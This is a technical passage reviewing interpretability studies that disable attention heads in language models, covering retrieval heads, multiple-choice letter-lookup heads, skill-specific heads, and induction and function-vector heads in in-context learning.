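A score of 0.000 could also mean that the model has stopped working altogether. Gema and colleagues checked this with three tasks that don't require searching a long text: naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 popular trivia questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy on these tasks stayed near its original level when the LOCOS heads were disabled.

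They combine the two results in a dissociation score. If $R_0$ and $P_0$ are the intact model's scores on NoLiMa and on the control tasks, and $R(k)$ and $P(k)$ are its scores with $k$ heads disabled, then

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

With 50 LOCOS heads disabled in Qwen3-8B, the first term of the dissociation score is (0.401 − 0.000)/0.401, or 1. The score is then 1 if accuracy on the control tasks does not fall, and 0.95 if it falls by 5 per cent of its original value. The score could exceed 1 only if accuracy on those tasks improved. If the 50 heads with the highest copying scores on ordinary needle tests are disabled instead, the first term is (0.401 − 0.292)/0.401, so the score would be only about 0.27 even with no loss on the control tasks. LOCOS reached the highest peak score in all six models.

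The arithmetic result also shows that the model can use some information from the prompt without the disabled heads, since answering "What is 47 + 23?" requires fetching both numbers. But all the control prompts are short, so they don't test whether the damaged model can still handle long prompts in general. A better control would put a trivia question after several thousand tokens of irrelevant text.

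### Questions that combine several facts

Gema and colleagues also tested the heads on two benchmarks that they had not used to choose them. One of these, MuSiQue, consists of questions that require two to four steps. To stop models from taking shortcuts, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined simple questions so that each step depends on the answer to an earlier one. A model that handles only single steps scores 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets of this kind. *ConRAG* (2026) quotes one of the questions, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The model gets 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors, and has to find where Giles died before it can look for the currency.

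BABILong hides short stories in long irrelevant text. The stories come from bAbI, an older set of 20 simple reasoning tasks (*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack*, 2024). Gema and colleagues used two tasks that involve tracking an object. In one story, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, picks it up again and goes to the kitchen. The football is now in the kitchen, but this is never stated, and the story also mentions several other rooms.

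Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Disabling random heads changed neither score by more than 0.05. The BABILong stories take place in only about half a dozen rooms, so 0.20 may be little better than guessing.

The other models gave less consistent results. Across six models and two benchmarks, disabling LOCOS heads lowered scores by at least 0.10 in eight of the 12 cases, and did more harm than disabling any other set in six. On MuSiQue, disabling the copying heads did more harm than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. This isn't surprising, because a MuSiQue answer is often a phrase that the model can copy once it has found the right paragraph. On BABILong, disabling the copying heads slightly raised accuracy in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, whereas disabling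 LOCOS heads lowered it in every model.

### Is the result circular?

LOCOS picks heads that raise the logit of the correct answer. Disabling them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything, so the drop on NoLiMa may seem inevitable.

Gema and colleagues responded by disabling the 50 heads with the lowest LOCOS scores, all of them negative. They describe these heads as strongly promoting the correct answer, but mainly from tokens outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed near its original level, as it did when they disabled random heads. If promoting the answer were all that mattered, ROUGE-L should have dropped here too.

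This control is imperfect because some of the lowest-scoring heads may oppose the answer. A head also gets a negative score if it attends to the needle and lowers the answer's logit, and disabling such a head should help the model. The lowest-scoring heads may also have less influence overall than the highest-scoring ones, since a few heads score far above the rest. A better control would disable heads with the same total effect on the answer's logit as the highest-scoring heads, regardless of which tokens that effect comes from.

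Other results are better evidence against circularity. Gema and colleagues ran a version of LOCOS that replaces $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $a_j$ and keeps the comparison between the needle and the rest. This version does not use the answer's logit, but disabling its top 50 heads still lowered Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L to 0.148. The transfer to MuSiQue and BABILong is further evidence, because most answers there are not the names that LOCOS used to choose the heads. Disabling the heads also did not damage the trivia and arithmetic scores, which it should have done if the heads simply promoted correct answers of every kind.

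### Where attention alone does better

The attention-only version of LOCOS also shows how much it helps to look at what a head writes. When 50 heads chosen on NoLiMa were disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 if the heads were selected by the copying score, 0.148 if by attention alone, and 0.000 if by LOCOS. More than half of LOCOS's improvement over the copying score thus came from dropping the requirement that tokens match and comparing the needle with the rest of the text. LOCOS had a larger advantage over the attention-only version in Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346), but the two did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

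In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone was better than LOCOS at finding important heads. Disabling its top 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 LOCOS heads. Attention alone was also better when 50 heads were disabled.

A likely cause of the Gemma result is the assumption that a head's output reaches the final matrix unchanged. Later heads can amplify or cancel that output, and later MLPs can transform it. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that point. The correction closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but disabling the first few heads it chose did less damage than disabling the first few chosen by plain LOCOS. The assumption therefore explains only part of the Gemma result, and a linear map can't capture what the MLPs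 do.

The same assumption favours late layers, because fewer layers remain to change a head's output. In Qwen3-8B, LOCOS's ten highest-scoring groups of heads (heads that share keys and values) are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. As a check, Gema and colleagues ran the model on a text without the needle, or with a scrambled one, and inserted one head's output at a time from a run with the intact needle. The heads that did most to restore the answer were also mainly in late layers, but only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in LOCOS's top ten. The LOCOS ranking is therefore better evidence about the top 50 heads as a group than about any one of them.

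### Following a chain of statements

In BABILong, it is hard to say which sentence a head should attend to at each moment. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) uses a task where this is clear. The prompt is a short program such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and the model has to say what D is. A line's parent line is the one that defines the variable on its right-hand side, so the parent of D = B is B = K. Each prompt mixes the lines of two or three separate chains like this one, and the model has to pick the starting word of the right chain.

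Ordinary models are bad at inferring answers from the text. The study tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and with three chains they reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 83.5 per cent with three lines to 41.5 per cent with five, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Disabling heads would have shown nothing on longer chains, because the model's accuracy was already close to chance.

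Jin and colleagues therefore trained a LoRA, a small addition to a model whose own weights stay frozen. It changes the residual vector $h$ at the input of one layer to $sh + BAh$, where $s$ is a number close to 1 and $A$ and $B$ are small matrices. Training these 65,537 parameters, less than 0.01 per cent of the model, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on two chains of 24 lines each from 15.5 to 99 per cent. The LoRA processes each token separately, so the model's original heads still have to carry information from one line to another.

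They then disabled the ten heads that attended most selectively to the parent line. The table shows accuracy on two mixed chains, where guessing gives 50%.

| Heads disabled | 8 lines | 12 lines | 16 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 87 | 89 |
| 10 parent-reading heads | 55 | 46 | 53 |
| 10 random heads from the same layers | 94 | 79 | 83 |
| 8 heads that read further up the chain | 79 | 68 | 65 |
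| 8 random heads from the same layers | 95 | 87 | 90 |

Each figure comes from 150 programs, so figures near 50 per cent have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Without its parent-reading heads, the model did no better than guessing which chain the variable belonged to.

A narrower test by Jin and colleagues supports this. They left all the heads running and blocked only the attention from each line to its parent in layers 14 to 22. Accuracy fell to 53, 48 and 55 per cent on chains of six, eight and 12 lines. When they instead blocked attention to the corresponding lines of the other chain, accuracy was 99, 93 and 90 per cent. Blocking attention to the parent only in layers 23 to 29 barely reduced accuracy, because the model had finished following the chain by then.

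A test on Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers several times, suggests that these heads have this role even without the LoRA. Disabling three parent-reading heads in the unmodified model lowered its accuracy on two-line chains from 91 to 75 per cent.

### Heads that link the question to the passage

LOCOS measures heads while the model writes its answer, but some of the work happens earlier. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* measures how much attention a head sends from the question to the relevant passages:

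$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{s \in q} \; \sum_{j \in D^*} a_{sj}$$

where $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $a_{sj}$ is the head's attention weight from $s$ to $j$. The score is then averaged over a set of questions. It doesn't need the answer, only a label that says which passages are relevant.

The study used 70 questions about long chat histories to choose heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Disabling the top 32, about 3 per cent of the model's heads, made it fail almost completely on an ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test. Disabling the top 32 copying heads, only eight of which were also in the first group, did much less damage, even though the copying score comes from that test.

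These query-focused heads seem to work at an earlier stage than the LOCOS heads. In Qwen3-8B they are in layers 17 to 20, while the LOCOS groups are in layers 29 to 34. Most of Jin and colleagues' parent-reading heads are also in the middle layers. Plausibly, middle-layer heads find the relevant passage and late heads turn it into an answer, so disabling either group is enough to lose the answer. However, LOCOS tends to select heads in late layers, which exaggerates the contrast, and none of these studies disabled both groups in the same model.

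### Boosting what the heads select

If disabling these heads makes a model lose track of the relevant text, then directing more attention to what they select should help it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DYSCO*. They started with a task in which the model traces a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 to about 20 per cent. Its query-focused heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5 per cent at most steps, but the amount of attention they gave it had fallen sharply.

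Before each new token, their method, DySCO, runs the model up to its middle layers, averages the attention of the query-focused heads and combines it with a fading average from earlier steps. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that receives 95 or 97.5 per cent of this attention, up to 8,192 tokens. Finally, it runs the whole model and adds $\log \beta$, with $\beta$ greater than 1, to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head. This multiplies their weights by $\beta$ before the softmax rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If $\beta$ were 3 and only one token were selected, a weight of 0.10 on that token would become 0.30/(0.30 + 0.90), or 0.25.

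The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, including a version that selects tokens with random heads and one that selects them once, at the start of the answer.

| | Path task, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | InfiniteBench multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| DySCO with a fixed selection | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

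Nearly all of the gain on the path task depends on using the right heads, but random heads provide almost half of the gain on LongBench v2, a set of reasoning questions about long documents. Ye and colleagues suggest that random heads still pick up a weak signal about which text is relevant.

The fixed selection does worse because the relevant text changes as the model works through a problem. Lin and colleagues saw the same in Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where different heads retrieved facts at different points in the answer.

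DySCO tests which tokens the heads select, not what those heads output, because it boosts the selected tokens in every head. It also can't do much for a model that already fails almost every time. On the path task with 32,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 1 to 2 per cent, while the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21 to 33 per cent.

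## Why can removing one head reduce a multiple-choice score to guessing?

To answer a lettered multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the correct option and then find the letter beside it in the prompt. If it can no longer find the letter, its score falls to chance, which is 25 per cent with four options, even if it can still identify the correct option.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separately measured knowing the answer and picking its letter in Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind. They scored MMLU once by the letter the model ranked highest and once by the full text of the option it ranked highest. Chinchilla 7B got 26 per cent by letter and 32 per cent by text, so it had a little knowledge that the letter score did not capture. Chinchilla 70B got 68 per cent by letter and 65 per cent by text. A second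 test only required the model to pick the option that matched a random token named in the question, which takes no knowledge. Only the 70B model did better than chance.

### How Chinchilla finds the letter

In Lieberum and colleagues' prompts, each letter comes before its option, as in "(B) people came to believe more in science and technology". The vector at "B" therefore can't contain the text of option B, so a head that attends to the letters can't recognise the right option there.

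Chinchilla 70B seems to answer multiple-choice questions in two steps. First, heads that Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right option and copy information about it to the final position. Later heads, called correct letter heads, use that information in their queries to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. Their queries and keys partly encode a position in a list, such as "second item". But when random capital letters replaced A to D, a simplified version of the heads' attention recovered only a third to half of the loss, so the heads also depend on the usual letters.

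Just 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads, together with 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80 per cent of the direct positive contributions to the right letter's logit. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the outputs of these 45 components on one question with their outputs from another. The model then mostly gave the letter for the question that supplied the outputs. They studied only six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well, so the experiment shows how the model picks a letter when it can answer the question.

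### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A gather head condenses each option into its last token, and an aggregate head in a later layer uses these summaries to pass on the right letter. They studied two heads most closely, L16H22 (layer 16, head 22, counting from zero) and L17H24.

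One of their example questions asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations. The options, each on its own line, are "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The steps are as follows:

1. At the line break after each option, L16H22 attends to the tokens of that line. At the second line break, it reads "B", "Access" and "Point" and writes a summary of them into the residual stream. Because the line break comes last, the summary can contain both the letter and the text.
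2. At the end of the prompt, L17H24 attends to the four line breaks and puts most of its weight on the second.
3. Its OV circuit passes on the letter stored there, which raises the logit of "B".

The second step works only if something at the final position matches the summary of option B. Bick and colleagues attribute the necessary knowledge to many heads and layers, but they don't trace how it reaches this head.

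They present these heads as a more general form of the ones in Chinchilla, but the steps come in a different order. Chinchilla's gatherers bring the right option's content to the end of the prompt, and its letter heads then look up the letter. Llama's gather head summarises all four options before the aggregate head picks one.

Bick and colleagues tested whether the heads work this way by restricting a pruned model's gather heads to attending within each option and its aggregate heads to attending to the summary tokens. They report that MMLU accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that the model needs nothing else from these heads to choose a letter.

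### The collapse in a pruned model

Bick and colleagues found L16H22 and L17H24 by removing layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison with MMLU, they averaged scores on six tests of science knowledge and common sense that score the full text of each answer. This average declined steadily as they removed layers, but the MMLU score didn't drop sharply until they removed layer 17. They therefore kept layers 0 to 17 of the original 32, which left a model of about 4 billion parameters, and then zeroed every head in layers 16 and 17 except the ones listed in the table.

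| Heads left in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU (%) | Full-text average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L16H22 and L17H24 | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| L17H24 only | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| L16H22 only | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 39.2 |

The score fell from 66.3 per cent to the level of guessing in a model that had almost no other heads left to do the same job. Bick and colleagues had already removed 14 layers and zeroed the 62 other heads in layers 16 and 17, including L17H27, which they identify as another aggregate head. The table is better evidence that the two remaining heads in those layers are enough than that an intact model needs them.

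The stable full-text average is also weaker evidence of intact knowledge than it looks. Four of the six tests have four options per question and the other two have two, so guessing would average about 33 per cent. The intact model scored 68.5 per cent, but the pruned model scored only six points above guessing, so pruning had already eliminated most of the margin above guessing before the heads were removed.

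A model that picks the right option for two thirds of academic questions must encode a good deal of knowledge about them, contrary to Bick and colleagues' conclusion that a model can do well on MMLU with limited knowledge. Perhaps the removed layers are needed to turn the stored knowledge into accurate probabilities for whole phrases, while L17H24 can produce a single letter without them. The full-text score would then fall even if the pruned model retained most of the relevant facts.

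### The intact Llama-3.1-8B

Bick and colleagues give no MMLU score for the otherwise intact model with just one of these heads removed. They do report a test in which the model looks up a value in a list of made-up pairs, such as "scallops:84". With 20 pairs, the intact model scored 85.6 per cent. Removing L16H22 lowered the score to 76 per cent, and removing L17H24 lowered it to 62 per cent. The loss from removing L17H24 grew with longer lists. Both heads matter in the intact model, but it can still look up many values when either one is removed.

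For the larger benchmarks, the researchers ranked heads by how much removing each one lowered performance on this lookup task, then disabled the top 10, 20 or 30. The table gives scores in per cent for the intact Llama-3.1-8B. BBH (Big-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The two versions of ARC-Challenge contain the same school science questions. In the chat version, the model writes its answer in a conversation, and in the standard version, the program compares the likelihoods of the full answers.

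| Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | ARC-Challenge, chat | ARC-Challenge, standard | Full-text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 45.1 | 84.3 | 54.9 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 37.7 | 77.1 | 51.6 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 64.8 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 29.0 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 64.4 |

With 20 heads disabled, about 2 per cent of the total, the MMLU score lost 70 per cent of its margin over guessing, while the full-text average lost only about a tenth. This is much stronger evidence for a lost lookup than the pruned model provides, because the full-text average had plenty of room to fall. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling 20 heads likewise cut the MMLU score from 60.3 to 32.2 per cent, but the full-text average only from 60.5 to 58.7.

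The two versions of ARC-Challenge use the same questions, so they allow a closer comparison. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chat score fell by 35 points and the standard score by 7.6. That smaller drop was still a quarter of the standard score's margin over guessing, so the damage went beyond the model's ability to look things up in the prompt.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the intact model solved only 27.3 per cent of the problems, whereas Bair and colleagues measured 78.5 per cent for the same model. Bick and colleagues' prompts or scoring probably led them to underestimate the model's ability, and disabling heads may have made that problem worse.

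They also don't report what happens when 20 random heads are disabled. Which heads they removed from Llama-3.1-8B is unclear. They call L17H24 one of the model's two clearly effective aggregate heads, but neither L17H24 nor L16H22 appears in the published list of its 50 most important heads. That list may have come from a different model, because it contains no head number above 23, although each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads.

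### Models with little or no attention

A state-space model has no attention, so it can't look back at an earlier token. It reads the text in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary, called its state. Such models often match transformers on full-text tests but do worse on MMLU unless they train for much longer. Bick and colleagues argue that much of this gap comes from difficulty with the lookup.

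Good evidence comes from adding heads instead of removing them. A state-space copy of Llama-3.1-8B, with each layer trained separately to imitate the matching Llama layer, scored 64 per cent on the full-text tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, against Llama's 67. Putting the original Llama layers back one at a time mostly helped little or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50 per cent. Restoring only L17H24 raised it to 44, and adding L17H27 brought it to 50. Disabling a head means replacing its output, which can lower a score by disturbing later layers, but that can't explain a gain from restoring heads. A single head also can't have supplied the facts for so many subjects, so the copy must already have stored many answers without being able to select their letters.

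State-space models also have units that move information between positions, and Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate patterns in these units too, though less sharply focused. In the fully trained Llamba-8B, disabling 30 of them lowered the MMLU score only from 60.7 to 58.1 per cent. Bick and colleagues attribute this small drop to duplication among many weaker units. The smaller Llamba-3B fits that explanation less well, since its score fell from 52.5 to 42.6 per cent when they disabled just ten units.

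Zamba2-7B is a hybrid model that combines state-space layers with a few attention layers. Bick and colleagues chose nine of its attention heads that mattered for MMLU and blocked them from reading, but only at the final position. MMLU fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while the full-text average stayed at about 70. Disabling ten heads chosen with the lookup task lowered MMLU by only about two points. The heads that find a letter among four options may therefore differ from those that find a value in a long list. Zamba2 also reuses its attention layers at several depths, so disabling a head at one depth may leave it working at others.

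A model can also learn to find letters without these heads. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) trained state-space versions of Llama-3.2-1B end to end, either with no attention heads or with the ten most important for the lookup task. The ten heads raised accuracy on that task from 13.2 to 99.0 per cent, but raised MMLU only from 39.2 to 42.1, compared with 46.0 for the original. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave a similar result, with lookup accuracy rising from 16 to 100 per cent and MMLU from 51.9 to 55.4. Four short options may fit well enough in a fixed-size state, although a list of 20 pairs does not. A collapse after ablation shows that a trained model relies on a head, but another model could learn the same task without it.

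### How many other skills depend on a few heads?

Bair and colleagues found the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B as part of a wider search that covered mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Testing 1,024 heads one at a time takes 1,024 benchmark runs, so they used compressed sensing, which finds a few large effects from a small number of combined measurements.

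For the mathematics heads, they ran the model 100 times on a sample of GSM8K, each time with a different 2 per cent of the heads disabled. Let $y_i$ be the accuracy in run $i$, and let $d_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was disabled in that run and 0 if not. They estimated the effect of each head, $e_j$, by choosing the values of $b$ and $e_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j d_{ij}\,e_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |e_j|$$

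where $n$ is the number of runs, $b$ is the estimated accuracy with all heads working, and $\lambda$ controls a penalty that pushes most effects to zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates. The table shows how much each score fell, in percentage points, when Bair and colleagues disabled the top five heads for that skill.

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
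|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

Disabling the mathematics heads never lowered the average over four general benchmarks by more than 3.7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling five random heads lowered GSM8K by about 6 points and MMLU by 0.2, so the mathematics heads matter more than most. Replacing the mathematics heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered GSM8K by 36.3 points. But the random heads didn't come from the same layers as the mathematics heads, and Bair and colleagues tested random heads in only one model.

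The evidence for the other skills is weaker. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, half of which were also used to choose the heads, and the drop in Qwen 2.5 14B had a standard deviation of 30 points. A head can also matter for one benchmark without supporting the whole skill. For example, removing the GSM8K heads from Llama 3.2 1B lowered its plain arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7 per cent.

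The search can miss heads as well. With 100 runs, it found on average only a third of the top five GSM8K heads identified by testing each head separately. It also assumes that the effects of heads add up. If either of two heads can perform the same function, performance drops only when both are disabled, which happens in about one run in 2,500 when 2 per cent of heads are disabled at random. The results therefore show that some skills depend on a few heads, but not how many such skills there are.

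Bair and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate skills in fewer heads. Their GSM8K results for Qwen don't show a steady trend with size. The five heads accounted for half of the 3B model's score, 73 per cent of the 7B model's and half of the 14B model's. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and finds that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. The components behind a task were far more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention than in those with standard attention. All six models that Bair and colleagues tested use grouped-query attention, so their results may not apply to models without it.

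### What a collapsed or stable score can mean

Bair and colleagues also searched for heads behind WMDP, a set of lettered multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Even when they tested every head in Llama 3.1 8B separately and set aside the universal heads that affect many tasks, they found no small group whose removal caused a large drop. They should have found L17H24 if removing it alone from the intact model destroyed the model's ability to choose letters. The collapse in Bick and colleagues' table therefore probably depends on the pruning.

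In the two smaller Llama models, though, removing a single head was enough to reduce the multiple-choice score to guessing. The table shows the effect of removing one head at a time from intact models. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag both score full answers, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. All figures are percentages.

| Model and head removed | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
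|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, L0H14 | 60.4 → 23.7 | 46.4 → 46.8 | 70.5 → 69.0 | 65.7 → 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, L0H22 | 45.9 → 24.6 | 38.1 → 38.0 | 60.7 → 61.0 | 32.9 → 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L1H29 | 68.0 → 23.2 | 55.2 → 22.8 | 79.3 → 30.0 | 78.5 → 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L1H31 | 68.0 → 67.8 | 55.2 → 22.4 | 79.3 → 31.5 | 78.5 → 1.3 |

Without L0H14, Llama 3.2 3B still solves mathematics problems, and it answers science questions as well as before when the score depends on the full text of each answer. It has most likely kept its knowledge but lost the ability to use the answer letters. But L0H14 can't be an aggregate head, because it is in the first layer, where each token's vector holds nothing from the rest of the prompt, so it can't identify the right option. Bair and colleagues don't establish what it does. It may prepare something that later heads need to match letters with options.

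Removing L1H29 from Llama 3.1 8B gives nearly the same MMLU score for a different reason. The model assigns extremely low probabilities to all the options, and on GSM8K it often repeats one sentence of its reasoning. A model can score 23 per cent on MMLU because it has lost the lookup or because it has largely stopped working, and distinguishing the two requires a full-text or written test.

The last row shows the opposite problem. Without L1H31, Llama 3.1 8B loses almost nothing on MMLU, but it falls to about the level of guessing on ARC-Challenge and solves almost no GSM8K problems. It also fails every HumanEval problem, down from 68.3 per cent solved. Its three WMDP scores, which also depend on choosing a letter, change by no more than 0.4 points. The model can evidently still choose the right letter but can no longer judge or write longer answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed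 12 per cent of heads with almost no change in MMLU, but that result alone couldn't rule out damage of this kind.

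## What happens to learning from examples in the prompt?

Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a language model will usually continue with "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model picks up the task from the examples without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains a few examples. Copying heads can't do this alone, because "late" isn't in the prompt.

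Some researchers also use "in-context learning" more broadly, to include a model's improvement at predicting tokens as it gets further into a text and has more to go on. This broader ability and learning from examples depend on partly different heads, and early work on disabling heads mostly measured the broader one.

### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which keeps repeating the name "Dursleys". The model reads the name as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When it reaches "urs" for the second time, two heads work together to predict "leys":

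1. At the first "leys", a head in an early layer has attended one position back and recorded in the residual stream that the preceding token was "urs". This is called a previous-token head.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches keys that carry the record "preceded by urs". The head therefore attends to the first "leys".
3. The head's OV circuit copies what it reads, which raises the logit of "leys".

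The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that the model never saw in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. But once a model has induction heads, it gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the same passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

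Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models' advantage in predicting late tokens over early ones grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or much of this advantage, which is expected if induction requires two heads in different layers.

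They tested this explanation by building the first step into the model. Each head's key at position $j$ became a mixture of two keys,

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

with $s$ between 0 and 1 learned in training. A single layer can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models did develop the advantage of late tokens, and deeper models developed it sooner.

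Olsson and colleagues disabled heads only in small models with one to six layers, using the pattern-preserving method. In the models without MLPs, nearly all of the advantage in predicting late tokens came from induction heads. They consider the evidence from small models with MLPs only suggestive, and they did not disable heads in their full-scale models.

For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on timing: induction heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning improves. It also gives examples of induction heads that do more than copy. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model matched abstract patterns as well. The prompt contained lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. At the colon, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention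 on earlier lines of the right category. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, but attention to the right lines doesn't show that the model needs the head.

### A score that can rise when the model gets worse

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. They used this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Later studies subtract the late loss from the early one, so a higher score means more benefit from context.

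The in-context learning score is the loss at an early token minus the loss at a later one, so an ablation that mainly hurts early predictions can appear to improve in-context learning. For example, if the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is 0.4. If disabling a head raises the losses to 3.3 and 2.7, the score rises to 0.6, even though the model now predicts both tokens worse.

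The 3-billion-parameter models in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* show the same problem without any ablation. Their scores fell during training because they improved more on early tokens than on late ones. One model, which runs a block of its layers twice, had a higher score than an ordinary model with the same number of layer steps. Yet its loss was higher than the ordinary model's near the beginning of the text and remained higher at the end.

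### Heads that carry a summary of the task

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. separately described another mechanism in 2023 and 2024. Some heads, called function-vector heads, write a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite", at the end of the prompt. Adding this function vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

To find them, the experimenter first averages each head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar{h}_t$. The next step is to shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might read "hot → short, tall → cold". The head's score is the amount by which inserting its average output raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

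$$S(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{x},\, h := \bar{h}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt. A head scores highly if its output can supply the task that the shuffled examples no longer show.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt searched for both kinds of head in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the layers. With shuffled examples, this restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

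### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

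That correlation had confounded earlier results. An experiment that disables the top 5 per cent of induction heads also disables a head at the 95th percentile for induction, even if the model relies on that head only for its function vector. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads without regard to overlap, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads. As they disabled more heads, the drop approached that from disabling function-vector heads, as the growing overlap would produce.

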